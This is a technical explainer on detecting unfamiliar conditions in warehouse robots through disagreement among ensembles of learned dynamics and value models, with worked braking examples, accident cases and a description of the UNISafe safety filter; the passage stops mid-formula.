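# Detecting unfamiliar conditions in warehouse robots from disagreement among learned models

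## Warehouse robots, their learned models and the conditions that change

Warehouse robots move, lift, pick and sort goods. Engineers used to program nearly all of their behaviour by hand, with explicit rules for where to drive and how to grip. Many robots now also depend on learned models, which are functions fitted to records of past operation. One model may predict where a vehicle will be a moment after a braking command, and another how likely a suction gripper is to hold a parcel. These predictions are reliable only under conditions that resemble the records, but in a warehouse the packaging changes, lamps fail, floors get wet and parts wear out. One way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train several models to make the same prediction and measure how much their outputs differ. A large difference, or disagreement, can indicate that the robot has met conditions its training did not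 cover.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported that almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Transport and logistics was the largest application, with 117,000. Mobile robots are still far more common than robots that grip. In an October 2026 interview relayed by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), Amazon's vice-president for robotics, Scott Dresser, said the company has more than a million robots, most of which carry things, and only some thousands of arms that handle goods directly.

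### What the robots do, and which parts of it they learn

The simplest mobile transporters are automated guided vehicles, which follow fixed physical or digital paths. DHL's *Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMRs)* contrasts them with autonomous mobile robots, which plan a route as they go and steer around obstacles. Amazon's transporters drive under a whole shelf, lift it and carry it to a workstation. Route-finding for large fleets has mostly relied on hand-designed search algorithms, but learned prediction is now being used as well. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The most accurate model predicts a robot's next action from information about that robot and its neighbourhood, and fixed rules then determine the resulting position. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout,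 a sequence of predicted future states.

On seven days of data from seven floors that were not used in training, this model's 60-second rollouts missed the robots' true paths by an average of 8.68 metres, even after the best alignment in time. Its error in predicting the share of time robots lose to congestion was only 3.4%. The model may therefore be accurate enough to forecast traffic, but it is far too coarse to steer robots. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Amazon reports that a fleet foundation model (one large model meant for many uses) now coordinates its robots. In June 2026, the company also unveiled a transporter that responds to conversational prompts (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

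Automated forklifts need more precision because their forks have to enter narrow openings in a pallet. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) uses a learned detector to find pallets and fork holes in images from a single standard camera. *ICP-Based Pallet Tracking for Unloading on Inclined Surfaces by Autonomous Forklifts* (2026) instead uses iterative closest point (ICP), a geometric procedure that aligns measured points with a reference shape and involves no learning. The forklift in *ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. It detects pallets with a model the team trained on synthetic depth images, while conventional software handles task management, motion planning and control. It works on construction sites, which are rougher than warehouses, and people there step in when it fails.

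Picking and sorting arms rely most on learned models, because nobody can write a rule for every object. Amazon's Cardinal arm, for example, uses suction to lift packages of up to 50 pounds from a pile, reads their labels and places them in carts. Conventional software still surrounds the learned model. Fortune (2026) reported that Nomagic runs the model in its picking robots inside what it calls a harness, and that it expects stronger models to make parts of the harness unnecessary. People still handle requests that the software can't. Huxiu reported that Amazon's Vulcan arm, which reaches into crowded shelf compartments, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 extractions in the first quarter of 2025, and that about 19.4% of requests went to a person because the software had found no workable plan.

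### Robin's pick-success predictor

Amazon has published unusually detailed figures on Robin, a robotic arm that stands beside a conveyor belt. Robin uses up to eight suction cups to lift one parcel at a time from a jumbled pile and set it on a small drive robot. Its core component is a value model, a learned function that predicts how well a task will go from a given state or action.

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the arm chooses a pick. A neural network outlines the packages in the camera image and labels their material. Conventional code then proposes candidate picks, each with a contact point, a tool orientation and a set of active cups. For each candidate, the software computes a list of features φ(x, p) from the scene x and the pick p. The predictor uses these features to estimate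 the probability that the arm will pick up the package and hold it until it reaches the drive robot, approximating an unknown function F(φ(x, p)). The robot executes the highest-ranked candidate that passes conventional checks for reach and collisions.

The most informative features included the height of the package, the flatness of its surface, the number of active suction cups and how squarely they meet the surface. Other features describe the neighbouring packages. The features do not include how weight is distributed inside the package or the condition of the suction cups.

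The training set held about 395,000 picks from hundreds of workcells, 335,226 of them successes and 59,646 failures. Li and colleagues oversampled the failures because a random sample would have contained very few. The raw outputs therefore probably underestimate the chance of success somewhat. This doesn't harm a ranking, but it would matter for an alarm threshold set on the raw outputs.

In a fleet-wide comparison with roughly 1.16 million picks per method, the best hand-written ranking rule succeeded in 92.28% of picks and the best learned ranking in 93.73%, which reduced the share of failed picks by almost a fifth. The learned ranking used the average score of five separately built models, each a large collection of decision trees. At the time, the system handled up to 5 million packages a day, and it handled over 200 million during the evaluation period. Later that year, Li, Keipour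 and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that it handled up to 6 million a day and had handled more than 2 billion in all, a total that probably includes packages from the years of hand-written rules.

Those figures are now out of date. A 2025 follow-up by Li, Keipour and colleagues, *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, adds a second model that shifts and rotates each candidate pick to raise its predicted success. Over 2 million picks, half with the new method and half without, the rate of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, about 20% fewer failures than the heuristic baseline. That baseline generated picks heuristically but already ranked them with a learned model. The test ran in workcells that resemble Robin's, not in production. The rate at which the arm lifted several packages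 at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%.

The follow-up also makes the robot depend more on its value model. The second model learned from the predictor's scores which way to move a pick, and a search for high scores will tend to find picks whose scores are too high as well as picks that are good.

Amazon's other line of work replaces the expert-designed features. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) trained an image-based predictor for loose items, which vary far more than parcels do. The network first learned to reconstruct missing parts of 343,000 pick scenes, then trained on nearly 275,000 labelled picks. It beat the older type of model that used expert-designed features. In the 2023 work on Robin, by contrast, an image-based network had done much worse than the decision trees. Huxiu's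 article of October 2026 still cites that 2023 comparison for Robin, and adds that Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026.

### Changes in what the robot sees and changes in what follows

Conditions around Amazon's Robin warehouse arms change over the year. Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*, an early account of the system, mentions cartoon characters on holiday packaging, new taping, a broken light, an address label stuck to the conveyor and a torn suction cup. To handle such changes, Amazon at the time retrained Robin every few days on data from the whole fleet and sent images on which the perception model had low confidence to human annotators.

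Such a gap between training conditions and present conditions is called distribution shift, and it comes in two forms that matter differently for an alarm. In an input shift, the model receives different inputs, but the same input would still lead to the same outcome. Cartoon characters on a cardboard box are an example, since the box looks new but the cups hold it as well as ever. In a dynamics shift, the same state and action lead to a different result, as when a floor has become slippery or a cup has torn. Many real changes combine the two. A glossy new mailer looks unfamiliar, and the cups may also grip it less well than its shape and flatness would suggest.

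The harm from ordinary drift is harder to measure than the retraining schedule suggests. Li and colleagues compared a predictor trained on older picks with one trained on recent picks. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a random successful pick gets a higher score than a random failed one (0.5 is no better than guessing). On picks near the centre of the package, the model trained on recent data scored 0.755 and the one trained on older data scored 0.725. They attribute the difference to how recent the data is, but the older set was also much smaller, with about 230,000 picks against 395,000. On picks from anywhere on the package, the model trained on older data did slightly better, at 0.807 against 0.802.

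A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action. For a transporter carrying a loaded shelf, it might take the position, the speed and a braking command, and predict the position and speed a tenth of a second later. If the transporter slides 20 centimetres further than predicted, the prediction error is 20 centimetres. A world model is a dynamics model that works on camera images. It compresses the images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and then predicts what comes next.

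### Why models diverge where data was thin

An ensemble is a set of models trained to make the same prediction but with different starting weights, data samples or designs, such as the five models behind Robin's score. In an invented example, five such models score a plain carton at 0.94, 0.95, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94, and a glossy pouch of a kind new to the warehouse at 0.91, 0.55, 0.78, 0.34 and 0.86. The pouch's average is about 0.69, a score that any mediocre pick could also get. The disagreement, which measures how far apart the five outputs are, marks the pouch as unfamiliar, but averaging discards this information.

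The models give similar scores for cartons because the training data constrains those scores. If the records contain ten thousand picks of similar cartons and 95% of them succeeded, a model that returned 0.6 for such a carton would be far off on thousands of examples, and training would correct it whatever its starting weights were. No example directly constrains the score for a glossy pouch if the records contain none. That score is a by-product of how the model fits the other examples, which depends on accidents such as its starting weights or the sample of picks in its training set. Models that differ in these ways usually give different scores for a pouch, though models with much in common can give the same wrong score.

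Disagreement of this kind is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more data. A few thousand labelled picks of the pouch would bring the five scores together. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that the model's inputs cannot resolve. Suppose a padded envelope may hold a book at one end or a scarf spread flat, and the arm drops half of all envelopes that look like it. With plenty of records, all five predictors will return about 0.5. The models agree even though the outcome is as uncertain as it could be, so an alarm based on disagreement correctly stays off. More records of the same sort would not reduce this uncertainty, but a sensor for weight distribution would, so the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which inputs the model receives.

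Robin's data partly show how a shortage of training examples affects a predictor. Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of the 395,000 training picks, nearly all of them close to the package centre, with picks spread over the whole package. AUROC rose from 0.802 to 0.848 on spread-out test picks but barely changed on central ones, from 0.755 to 0.758, so the shortage of off-centre examples had weakened the predictor on those picks. The experiment compared only accuracy and does not show whether an ensemble would have disagreed more on them. Li and colleagues report only an impression, from what they call anecdotal studies, that ensembles of their tree models captured uncertainty very well.

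An alarm based on disagreement also assumes that unfamiliar conditions will give the models unfamiliar input, and this assumption can fail. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable portion of failed picks to factors outside their feature set, such as worn suction cups. A parcel's features are the same whether the cups are sound or torn, so five predictors could keep agreeing on a score of 0.95 while the arm repeatedly dropped parcels.

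## Listing the changes to detect and what the robot can sense of each

Before training any models, an engineer could find a gap like Robin's missing information about its suction cups by listing "worn suction cup" as a change to detect and looking for an input that changes as a cup wears out. A list of such changes is the core of an alarm's specification. It should come first because it determines which sensors the robot needs and how many seconds of history the models must receive, and both are hard to change once the team has collected its training data. A list written after training also tends to fill up with changes the detector already catches.

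### Drawing up the list

The list can start with manufacturers' manuals, which state the conditions a robot was built for. Omron limits its MD-900 transporter to slopes of 5 degrees and requires the friction coefficient of a ramp, the ratio of maximum grip to the weight pressing on the surface, to be at least 0.8 "at all times". Engineers can use that figure as a threshold, but the robot has no obvious way to measure the coefficient. MiR warns in its *General safety precautions* for a robotic pallet jack that fine dust can damage the hydraulic seals and that the leaking oil can make the floor slippery, so the robot can cause a shift in its own dynamics.

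Accident records add changes that manuals cover only briefly, such as spills. RecallCheck relays a report held by the US workplace-safety agency OSHA about a worker at a food distributor in Montgomery, New York. In May 2019 the worker lost control of a powered pallet jack in a milk spill, jumped off and was trapped between the jack and the racking. An automated truck would have encountered the same spill.

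Several changes can also occur at once. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses a grid of situations for a vehicle that patrols warehouse rooms joined by automatic doors and may encounter other vehicles or human workers. A grid makes it harder to overlook a combination such as a heavily loaded robot on a wet floor with people nearby.

The table has eight entries for a transporter driving at 2 m/s and a suction arm like Robin. The deadlines are examples, and a site would have to work out its own. The site would also have to state how large each change must be before it matters, because a physical test for "wet floor" needs a friction value.

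| Change | Kind of shift | Where evidence appears | Likely harm | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | Dynamics shift | Wheel rotation compared with actual movement; sometimes the camera image | Robot overruns its stopping point | About 1.4 s before the normal braking point |
| Heavier load | Input shift if the model receives a load-cell reading, otherwise dynamics shift | Load cell; motor current during acceleration | Tipping, unstable goods, longer stops | Before the robot leaves the pickup point |
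| Worn suction cup | Dynamics shift | Vacuum sensor; record of drops | Repeated drops | Within tens of picks |
| New packaging | Input shift, often with a dynamics shift | Camera and depth images; result of the grip | Failed or double picks | Before the arm moves |
| Changed lighting | Input shift | Camera images; laser measurements in strong sunlight | Missed pallets, lost position | Before the next action that relies on the image |
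| Moved racking | Input shift if the model receives the laser scan | Mismatch between scan and map | Wrong position estimate, collision | Before the robot enters the aisle |
| Delayed sensor data | Dynamics shift, because the recorded state is out of date | Timestamps | Late braking and steering | Before the distance travelled during the delay exceeds the clearance |
| People in a robot-only aisle | Input shift if a sensor covers them, otherwise no change in the inputs | Safety laser scanner, camera, gate contact | Crushing or impact | On entry to the aisle |

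For load, the kind of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If they include weight, a heavier shelf is a new input value with a predictable result. If they don't, the robot now stops differently at the same recorded speed and braking command.

Some changes, such as delayed data, hardly need a learned alarm. A transporter moving at 2 m/s on data that is 100 milliseconds old is 0.2 metres further along than its software assumes, but the delay can be detected directly by comparing timestamps. Changed lighting is harder to detect with one simple check because it can affect several sensors. Omron warns in *General Hazards* that reflective surfaces can interfere with a robot's laser, and tells users to keep the robot out of intense light such as direct sunlight.

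The worn cup must be detected within tens of picks, which limits the evidence the robot can use. If wear doubled Robin's failure rate of about 6.3% and picks failed independently, the expected number of extra failures would take about 135 picks to reach three standard deviations of the normal variation, which is too slow. A vacuum sensor might reveal the cup's leak on the first pick, which is a reason to fit one.

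### Working out the deadline for a wet floor

Friction can brake a robot with a force of at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The maximum deceleration is therefore μg, and a robot travelling at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop. At 2 m/s, that is 0.34 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and 0.68 metres with 0.3. These figures assume a level floor, brakes strong enough to use all the available grip, and the robot's whole weight on braked wheels. If half the weight rests on free-turning castors, both distances double.

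Suppose the robot begins full braking 0.34 metres from a pallet, which is just enough distance to stop on the dry floor. On the wet floor it reaches the pallet 0.2 seconds after braking begins, still moving at 1.41 m/s, with half its kinetic energy left. An alarm triggered by the slide comes too late to help this robot, which is already braking as hard as the floor allows, but the alarm could still protect the robots behind it.

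To help the first robot, the alarm must leave it time to slow down before the point where it would normally start braking. The robot must slow to 2 × √(0.3/0.6), or 1.41 m/s, to be able to stop within 0.34 metres on the wet floor. At 0.5 m/s², the default deceleration in Omron's instructions for the MD-900, slowing from 2 to 1.41 m/s takes 1.2 seconds and 2.0 metres. If the software needs another 0.2 seconds to raise the alarm and act on it, the robot covers another 0.4 metres. The alarm must therefore come about 2.4 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before the normal braking point.

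Braking harder shortens this distance. At the limit of the wet floor's grip, the same reduction in speed takes only 0.34 metres, but the robot may slide or its load may shift. A spare margin helps more reliably. A robot that normally stops 0.34 metres short of obstacles would barely avoid the pallet even without an alarm, so the specification should record the margin along with the deadline.

The friction values also need checking at the site. ResinDek's *AGV and AMR Robotic Traffic for Ground Floors* reports averages of 0.62 dry and 0.47 wet for a coating the company sells for robot floors, which would give stopping distances of 0.33 and 0.43 metres. The company measured these values with a standard test sensor, and a robot wheel may grip differently. On that floor, a value of 0.3 would mean either a different tyre or a surface contaminant more slippery than water. A change of tyre alone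 can make that much difference, since typical plastics have roughly half the friction of clean, dry rubber on concrete, according to the University of Florida's *Friction coefficients between different wheel/tire materials and concrete*.

### Can the model's inputs reveal the change?

The deadline is useful only if evidence of the change reaches the model in time. The quantity that changes is identifiable from the model's inputs only if different values of it produce different inputs. Suppose floors with friction coefficients of 0.6 and 0.3 produce exactly the same record of positions, speeds and commands. Each model in the ensemble then makes the same prediction for both floors, so the disagreement among the models is also the same. Adding models or lowering the alarm threshold would not help distinguish the two floors.

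A robot with a load cell can sense an unusually heavy load directly. If the training data covers loads up to 300 kilograms and the cell reads 450, the models receive that reading as an input before the robot moves. Their predictions may then disagree, although a fixed limit on the reading would be a simpler way to detect the overload.

Most robots have no such sensor for friction. They can infer it only from how the robot or the object moved, and gentle movement reveals very little. Decelerating at 0.5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.05, and both the dry and wet floors exceed that. Records of ordinary driving on the two floors would therefore be almost identical, apart from slight differences in wheel slip. A clear difference appears only when the robot brakes harder than the wet floor allows, at more than 2.9 m/s², which is almost six times the default setting. A site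 could schedule hard test stops in an empty aisle, but each stop would reveal the friction only at that spot.

Whether a robot can detect a change can depend on how it is moving. McKinnon and Schoellig (2018), in *Experience Recommendation for Long Term Safe Learning-based Model Predictive Control*, drove a 900-kilogram ground robot around courses in a parking lot. They assumed that it could not directly measure changes in payload, terrain, weather or tyre pressure. Their software fitted a separate local dynamics model to each earlier run, compared the models' predictions with the last three seconds of motion, and reused data from the run that matched best. In one configuration they multiplied the robot's turning commands by 0.7. The software tended to choose runs from the correct configuration in sharp corners, but it sometimes chose runs from the wrong one on straight sections, because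 the robot moved similarly in both configurations there.

McKinnon and Schoellig also loaded the robot with about 180 kilograms of gravel, a fifth of its own weight. This changed its motion so little that using loaded data for the unloaded robot, or the reverse, made no noticeable difference over a run. A load cell would have registered the gravel before the robot moved. Missing the load did little harm to accurate path-following, which was their purpose, but it would be unacceptable for an alarm meant to prevent tipping.

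A robot can sometimes tell from its motion that something has changed, but not what. Bartkowiak, Paszkowiak and colleagues (2019), in *Experimental Study into the Torsional Friction between AGV Wheel and Various Floors*, pressed nine types of wheel for automated vehicles against concrete and two resin floors and measured the torque needed to turn them. The torque rose roughly in proportion to the load and depended strongly on the floor. If a steering motor suddenly needs 20% more torque, the robot may be carrying 20% more weight or standing on a floor with 20% more turning friction. The robot can't distinguish these cases from the torque alone, but it can if it also has a load cell.

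The specification should therefore state how much history the model receives and which manoeuvres that history must contain. Three seconds may be enough for a worn tyre or a new load, which stay the same for a whole trip. But a robot at 2 m/s crosses a one-metre puddle in half a second, and McKinnon and Schoellig's method works only if the stretch just driven is a good guide to the stretch ahead. Before its wheels reach the puddle, the robot can detect it only with a camera, and clear water on a glossy floor may barely show in the image. Reports from robots that have already crossed the spot may be more useful.

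### Dangerous changes that leave the inputs normal

Of the changes in the table, a person entering a robot area has the gravest consequences, and the evidence often comes late or not at all. RecallCheck's *Amazon Fulfillment Center* relays an OSHA report that a drive unit hit a worker walking on the robotics floor in Colorado Springs in August 2024 and broke his ankle. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* contains an OSHA abstract about a worker who was busy with one automated vehicle in June 2021 when a second drove its forks into his leg. Neither account includes what the vehicles' sensors registered. Omron warns that its robots' brakes cannot be relied on when someone suddenly steps into their path, so the table sets the deadline for detection at entry to the aisle. A gate contact can meet that deadline even when shelves hide the person from the robot.

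A sensor can also respond to the wrong thing. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes a death in December 2015. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets, stuck to the vehicles' forks and triggered the obstacle alarm. The worker was probably reaching for such a strip from under the raised forks, outside the area the safety sensor covered. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* likewise reports that once the plastic was gone, the vehicle resumed operation and the forks came down on him. The worker himself had triggered no alarm, so the specification should mark where each sensor's coverage ends, as well as which sensor is responsible for each change.

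In another accident, the change was in the software. OSHA's accident summary 116785.015, reproduced in The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, describes an employee who was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle on 24 May 2019. The vehicle's software had excluded the area where she was working, but someone had changed it to mark the area as "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried to press the rear emergency stop, which failed. She was taken to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

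The summary does not mention any learned models. If the vehicle had used a dynamics model, the model would have received a familiar load, floor and set of commands, and the vehicle may have moved exactly as predicted. A value model trained to predict whether a pallet will reach its assigned place could have given this delivery a high score, since the pallet did reach its place. Neither kind of ensemble would have received an unfamiliar input that could make its members disagree, unless the inputs included the employee or the history of the area's status.

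The evidence was in the vehicle's configuration, so software that compared the current map with the last approved version would have found the newly opened area before the vehicle moved. It could have kept the area closed until someone had inspected it. Muting of personnel detection is another such setting. Omron's *MD Series Platform User's Manual* lists a separate light signal for robots operating where this detection is muted. The specification should therefore also include changes to zones and muted areas, and assign them a configuration check instead of an ensemble.

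## Training several dynamics models and measuring their disagreement

An ensemble of dynamics models can help detect changes that affect the models' inputs, such as a heavier load on a robot with a load cell. A team collects transitions, chooses the models' inputs and trains several models on them. The software then compares the models' predictions for each new state and action. It doesn't need the outcome for this comparison, so it can make it before the robot acts.

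### Collecting transitions and choosing inputs

A transition consists of the robot's state, the action it then took and the state that followed. A robot that logs ten transitions a second collects 36,000 an hour, but consecutive ones are nearly identical, so the variety of loads, floors and manoeuvres matters more than the number of transitions.

The records also determine which conditions count as familiar. If they include many trips over a wet ramp, and the inputs indicate that the ramp is wet, the models will learn to predict such trips and probably agree on the next one. A team that wants an alarm on wet ramps should keep those trips out of the training data and save them for testing.

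The inputs determine which differences the models can learn. Murillo-González and Liu (2025), in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning*, compared how a real ground robot moved on several types of terrain after the same command, 0.5 m/s straight ahead. The movements differed between terrains, but an estimate that pooled all the records smoothed out the differences. A model without terrain information can learn only from the pooled records, so it treats the effect of the terrain as noise. To address this, their software infers the current conditions from recent motion and gives an ensemble of dynamics models a label for those conditions as an extra input.

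Murillo-González and Liu also weighted the training records, because a robot spends much longer in some conditions than in others. With 9,000 transitions on concrete and 1,000 on a ramp, each ramp transition would count nine times as much as a concrete one. This should improve predictions on ramps. It may also make an alarm not sensitive enough there, because the models would all fit the few ramp records closely and so disagree less.

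If the models predict several quantities, the team has to put them on a common scale. Otherwise a disagreement of 2 degrees in heading would outweigh one of 0.3 metres in position just because the number is larger. Dividing each quantity by its usual variation in the training data avoids this.

### Training the members

Each member is usually a neural network that returns two numbers for every quantity it predicts. The mean m is its best guess, and the variance v describes how widely outcomes scatter around that guess. If the robot then observes the value y, the training loss for that transition is

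loss = (y − m)² / v + log v

Apart from constants, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density of y under a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and variance v. The first term grows with the error, and faster when v is small. The second term stops the network from avoiding that penalty by always returning a very large v.

Suppose a transporter's stopping point varies by about 3 centimetres between approaches that look identical in the records. For an error of 0.03 metres, the loss is −6.0 if the network predicts a standard deviation (the square root of v) of 0.03 metres, −0.2 if it predicts 0.01 and −4.5 if it predicts 0.10. The average loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error, so training pushes v towards the actual scatter, and each member's own variance comes to represent aleatoric uncertainty. After enough training, all the members predict a standard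 deviation of about 0.03 metres for such a stop.

Members trained from the same starting weights, on the same data and in the same order, would never disagree. The simplest way to make them differ is to give each one random starting weights. A team can also resample the data for each member by drawing trips at random with replacement, as many as the records contain. Each member then trains on about 63% of the trips, some of them more than once. Drawing whole trips is better than drawing single transitions, because with single transitions almost every omitted one would have a near-identical neighbour in the sample.

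Resampling makes the models differ most where a prediction is based on few trips, but it also leaves each model with less data. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained each of their three models on a resampled set of 4,000 episodes from a simulated block-pushing task, although they had 8,000 available.

This way of training comes from the deep ensembles that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. In 2018, Chua and colleagues' PETS combined ensembles of Gaussian dynamics models with planning. MOReL and MOPO, both from 2020, used ensembles to learn control policies from fixed datasets while discouraging the policies from relying on uncertain predictions. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) point out that the two methods measured uncertainty differently. MOReL used the largest distance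 between any two members' predictions, whereas MOPO used the largest variance that any one member predicted, which does not measure disagreement.

### Three scores for disagreement

Suppose five members predict how far a transporter will travel in one second. For a familiar load, they predict 0.98, 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.02 metres. For a measured load heavier than any in training, they predict 0.80, 0.95, 1.10, 0.90 and 1.05 metres. The average falls only from 1.00 to 0.96 metres, but the gap between the lowest and highest predictions grows from 0.04 to 0.30 metres.

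The simplest score is the variance of the predicted means. With K members, means m₁ to m_K and their average m̄, it is

variance = (1/K) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)²

Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in metres. It rises from 0.014 to 0.107.

The largest pairwise distance is the gap between the two members that differ most:

distance = maxᵢ,ⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ|

The disagreement score rises from 0.04 to 0.30 metres. This score is easy to explain to an operator, but it depends on only two members of the ensemble, so one badly trained network can determine it.

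The Jensen–Rényi divergence also uses the members' own variances. It is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the distribution obtained by pooling all the members' predictions, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the members return the same distribution, however wide, pooling adds no spread and the score is zero. For Gaussian predictions, one version of the score, based on Rényi entropy of order 2, has an exact formula:

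divergence = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ D(i, j)] + (1/K) Σᵢ log D(i, i)

D(i, j) = exp[−(mᵢ − mⱼ)² / (2(vᵢ + vⱼ))] / √(vᵢ + vⱼ)

D(i, j) measures how much the predictions of members i and j overlap. When the members predict several quantities, D is the product of its values for the individual quantities, provided the members model the noise in each as independent.

The table shows the three scores for the example. The members' own standard deviations are invented, and the last row repeats the heavy-load case with members that predict much noisier outcomes.

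| Case | Each member's own standard deviation | Standard deviation of the means | Largest pairwise distance | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar load | 0.03 m | 0.014 m | 0.04 m | 0.10 |
| Heavier load | 0.03 m | 0.107 m | 0.30 m | 1.24 |
| Heavier load, noisier outcomes expected | 0.15 m | 0.107 m | 0.30 m | 0.22 |

With five members, the variance requires five differences from the average, the pairwise score ten distances, and the divergence fifteen overlaps. These calculations take negligible compute compared with running the networks. The divergence, however, is reliable only if the members' variances are accurate. The drop from 1.24 to 0.22 is appropriate if heavy loads do make the robot's travel as erratic as the members predict. But if the training data contains no such loads, the members can't have learned how erratic the travel is, and inflated variances could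 hide the disagreement that should trigger the alarm.

Two other properties of the divergence affect the choice of threshold. If the members' variances are equal, it cannot exceed log K, or 1.61 for five members, so it barely distinguishes large disagreements from very large ones. It can also be negative if the variances differ greatly. Two members with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 metre give a divergence of −0.95, although they disagree strongly about the noise.

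Some software instead adds the average of the members' own variances to the variance of the means. In the example, the square root of this sum rises from 0.033 to 0.111 metres, a factor of 3.3 instead of 7.5, because the sum includes noise that stays constant. "Ensemble variance" can refer to either quantity, so it helps to check which formula a library uses.

Lu and colleagues compared the combined version with the largest pairwise distance on data from two simulated robots, a runner and a hopper. On records collected with behaviour unlike that in training, the square root of the combined variance had a rank correlation with actual prediction error of 0.82 for the runner and 0.79 for the hopper, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for the pairwise distance. The choice of measure mattered even less in Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing task, where the spread of the means and the largest pairwise distance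 ranked rollouts in almost the same order, with a rank agreement of 0.993.

Lu and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to an alarm. They used each score to identify the 10% of steps in imagined rollouts with the largest prediction errors, and then the 10% furthest from any training record. Both scores reached an AUROC of 0.90 for the largest errors, but only 0.79 (combined variance) and 0.77 (pairwise distance) for the steps furthest from the data. The models sometimes agreed far from the training data, in some cases because they had generalised correctly, so low disagreement is weak evidence that conditions are familiar.

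### Members, encoders and prediction length

Recent ensembles have three to ten members, and no experiment has established a best number. Lu and colleagues found that the best number depended on the task, the data and the score, and their automatic search over 1 to 15 members selected 6 to 13 in twelve simulated settings. More members make the score steadier. If the predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from three of them would vary by about 52% of its average value, compared with 36% for five and 24% for ten. The largest pairwise distance would also be about a third greater with ten members than with five, so a team that adds members has to set a new threshold.

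When the ensemble members are world models, the designer must decide whether they should share an image encoder, the network that compresses camera images into a latent state. A shared encoder runs only once per image, and the members' outputs are easy to compare because they all predict the same latent variables. But no member can use information that the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about filters that assess safety from a latent state, which can distinguish situations only by the information the encoder keeps.

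Separate encoders might preserve different details, but they would require several times the computation. Their latent numbers would also have no common meaning, so the team would have to convert each prediction into a physical quantity, such as position in metres, before comparing the predictions.

Randomised priors are another way to make the members differ, and they need fewer resources. Each member adds the output of a fixed, untrained random network to that of its trainable network. During training, the trainable network learns to cancel the random network's output wherever there is data. It doesn't learn to do this where there is no data, so the members' predictions should differ there. Khan and Šiljak name different encoders and randomised priors as possible remedies for members that are too alike, but they tested neither.

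The members can predict a single step or a rollout of many steps. Longer predictions could give earlier warning. If each step covers a tenth of a second, a transporter that needs 1.4 seconds to prepare for a wet floor would need predictions 14 steps ahead. But disagreement becomes less informative at later steps. In Khan and Šiljak's task, its rank correlation with the physical error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth.

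Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a similar problem in four simulated movement tasks. They trained five one-step predictors alongside a world model and used the world model to generate 50-step rollouts. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the disagreement started high but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The predicted states had drifted back towards familiar ones. Models that work on measured positions and speeds may behave better, since Lu and colleagues found that the errors of such models came in spikes from which a rollout could recover.

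Comparing the models' predictions one step ahead is enough to detect a change that appears in the inputs immediately, such as a heavy shelf measured by a load cell. A longer rollout would not help detect a puddle that does not yet appear in the inputs.

### UNISafe: an ensemble beside a world model

The leading recent use of disagreement among dynamics models is UNISafe, a safety filter for robots that act on camera images. A safety filter checks each action that a person or control program proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds UNISafe on a world model trained from recorded trajectories. A classifier marks latent states that represent failures, such as a toppled block. A value model learns from imagined rollouts whether the robot could still avoid every such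 state by acting optimally.

This filter depends on the world model predicting outcomes correctly. In one example, the training records never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden region. When the world model simulated the car driving in, its next images showed the car jumping to a safe place, so the manoeuvre looked harmless. The latent state after the jump was ordinary, and only the transition to it was suspicious. Seo and colleagues therefore measure disagreement about the transition, using the current latent state and the action as inputs.

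The ensemble members are small networks trained alongside the finished world model, each with five fully connected layers. They learn to predict the mean and variance of the next latent state with the Gaussian loss. All members use the same data and differ only in their starting weights. The ensemble had ten members for the car and five for each robot-arm task. UNISafe measures their disagreement by Jensen–Rényi divergence and compares it with a threshold that Seo and colleagues obtained by conformal calibration.

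UNISafe treats a transition above the threshold as a failure in its own right, just like a toppled block. Its safety margin is

margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

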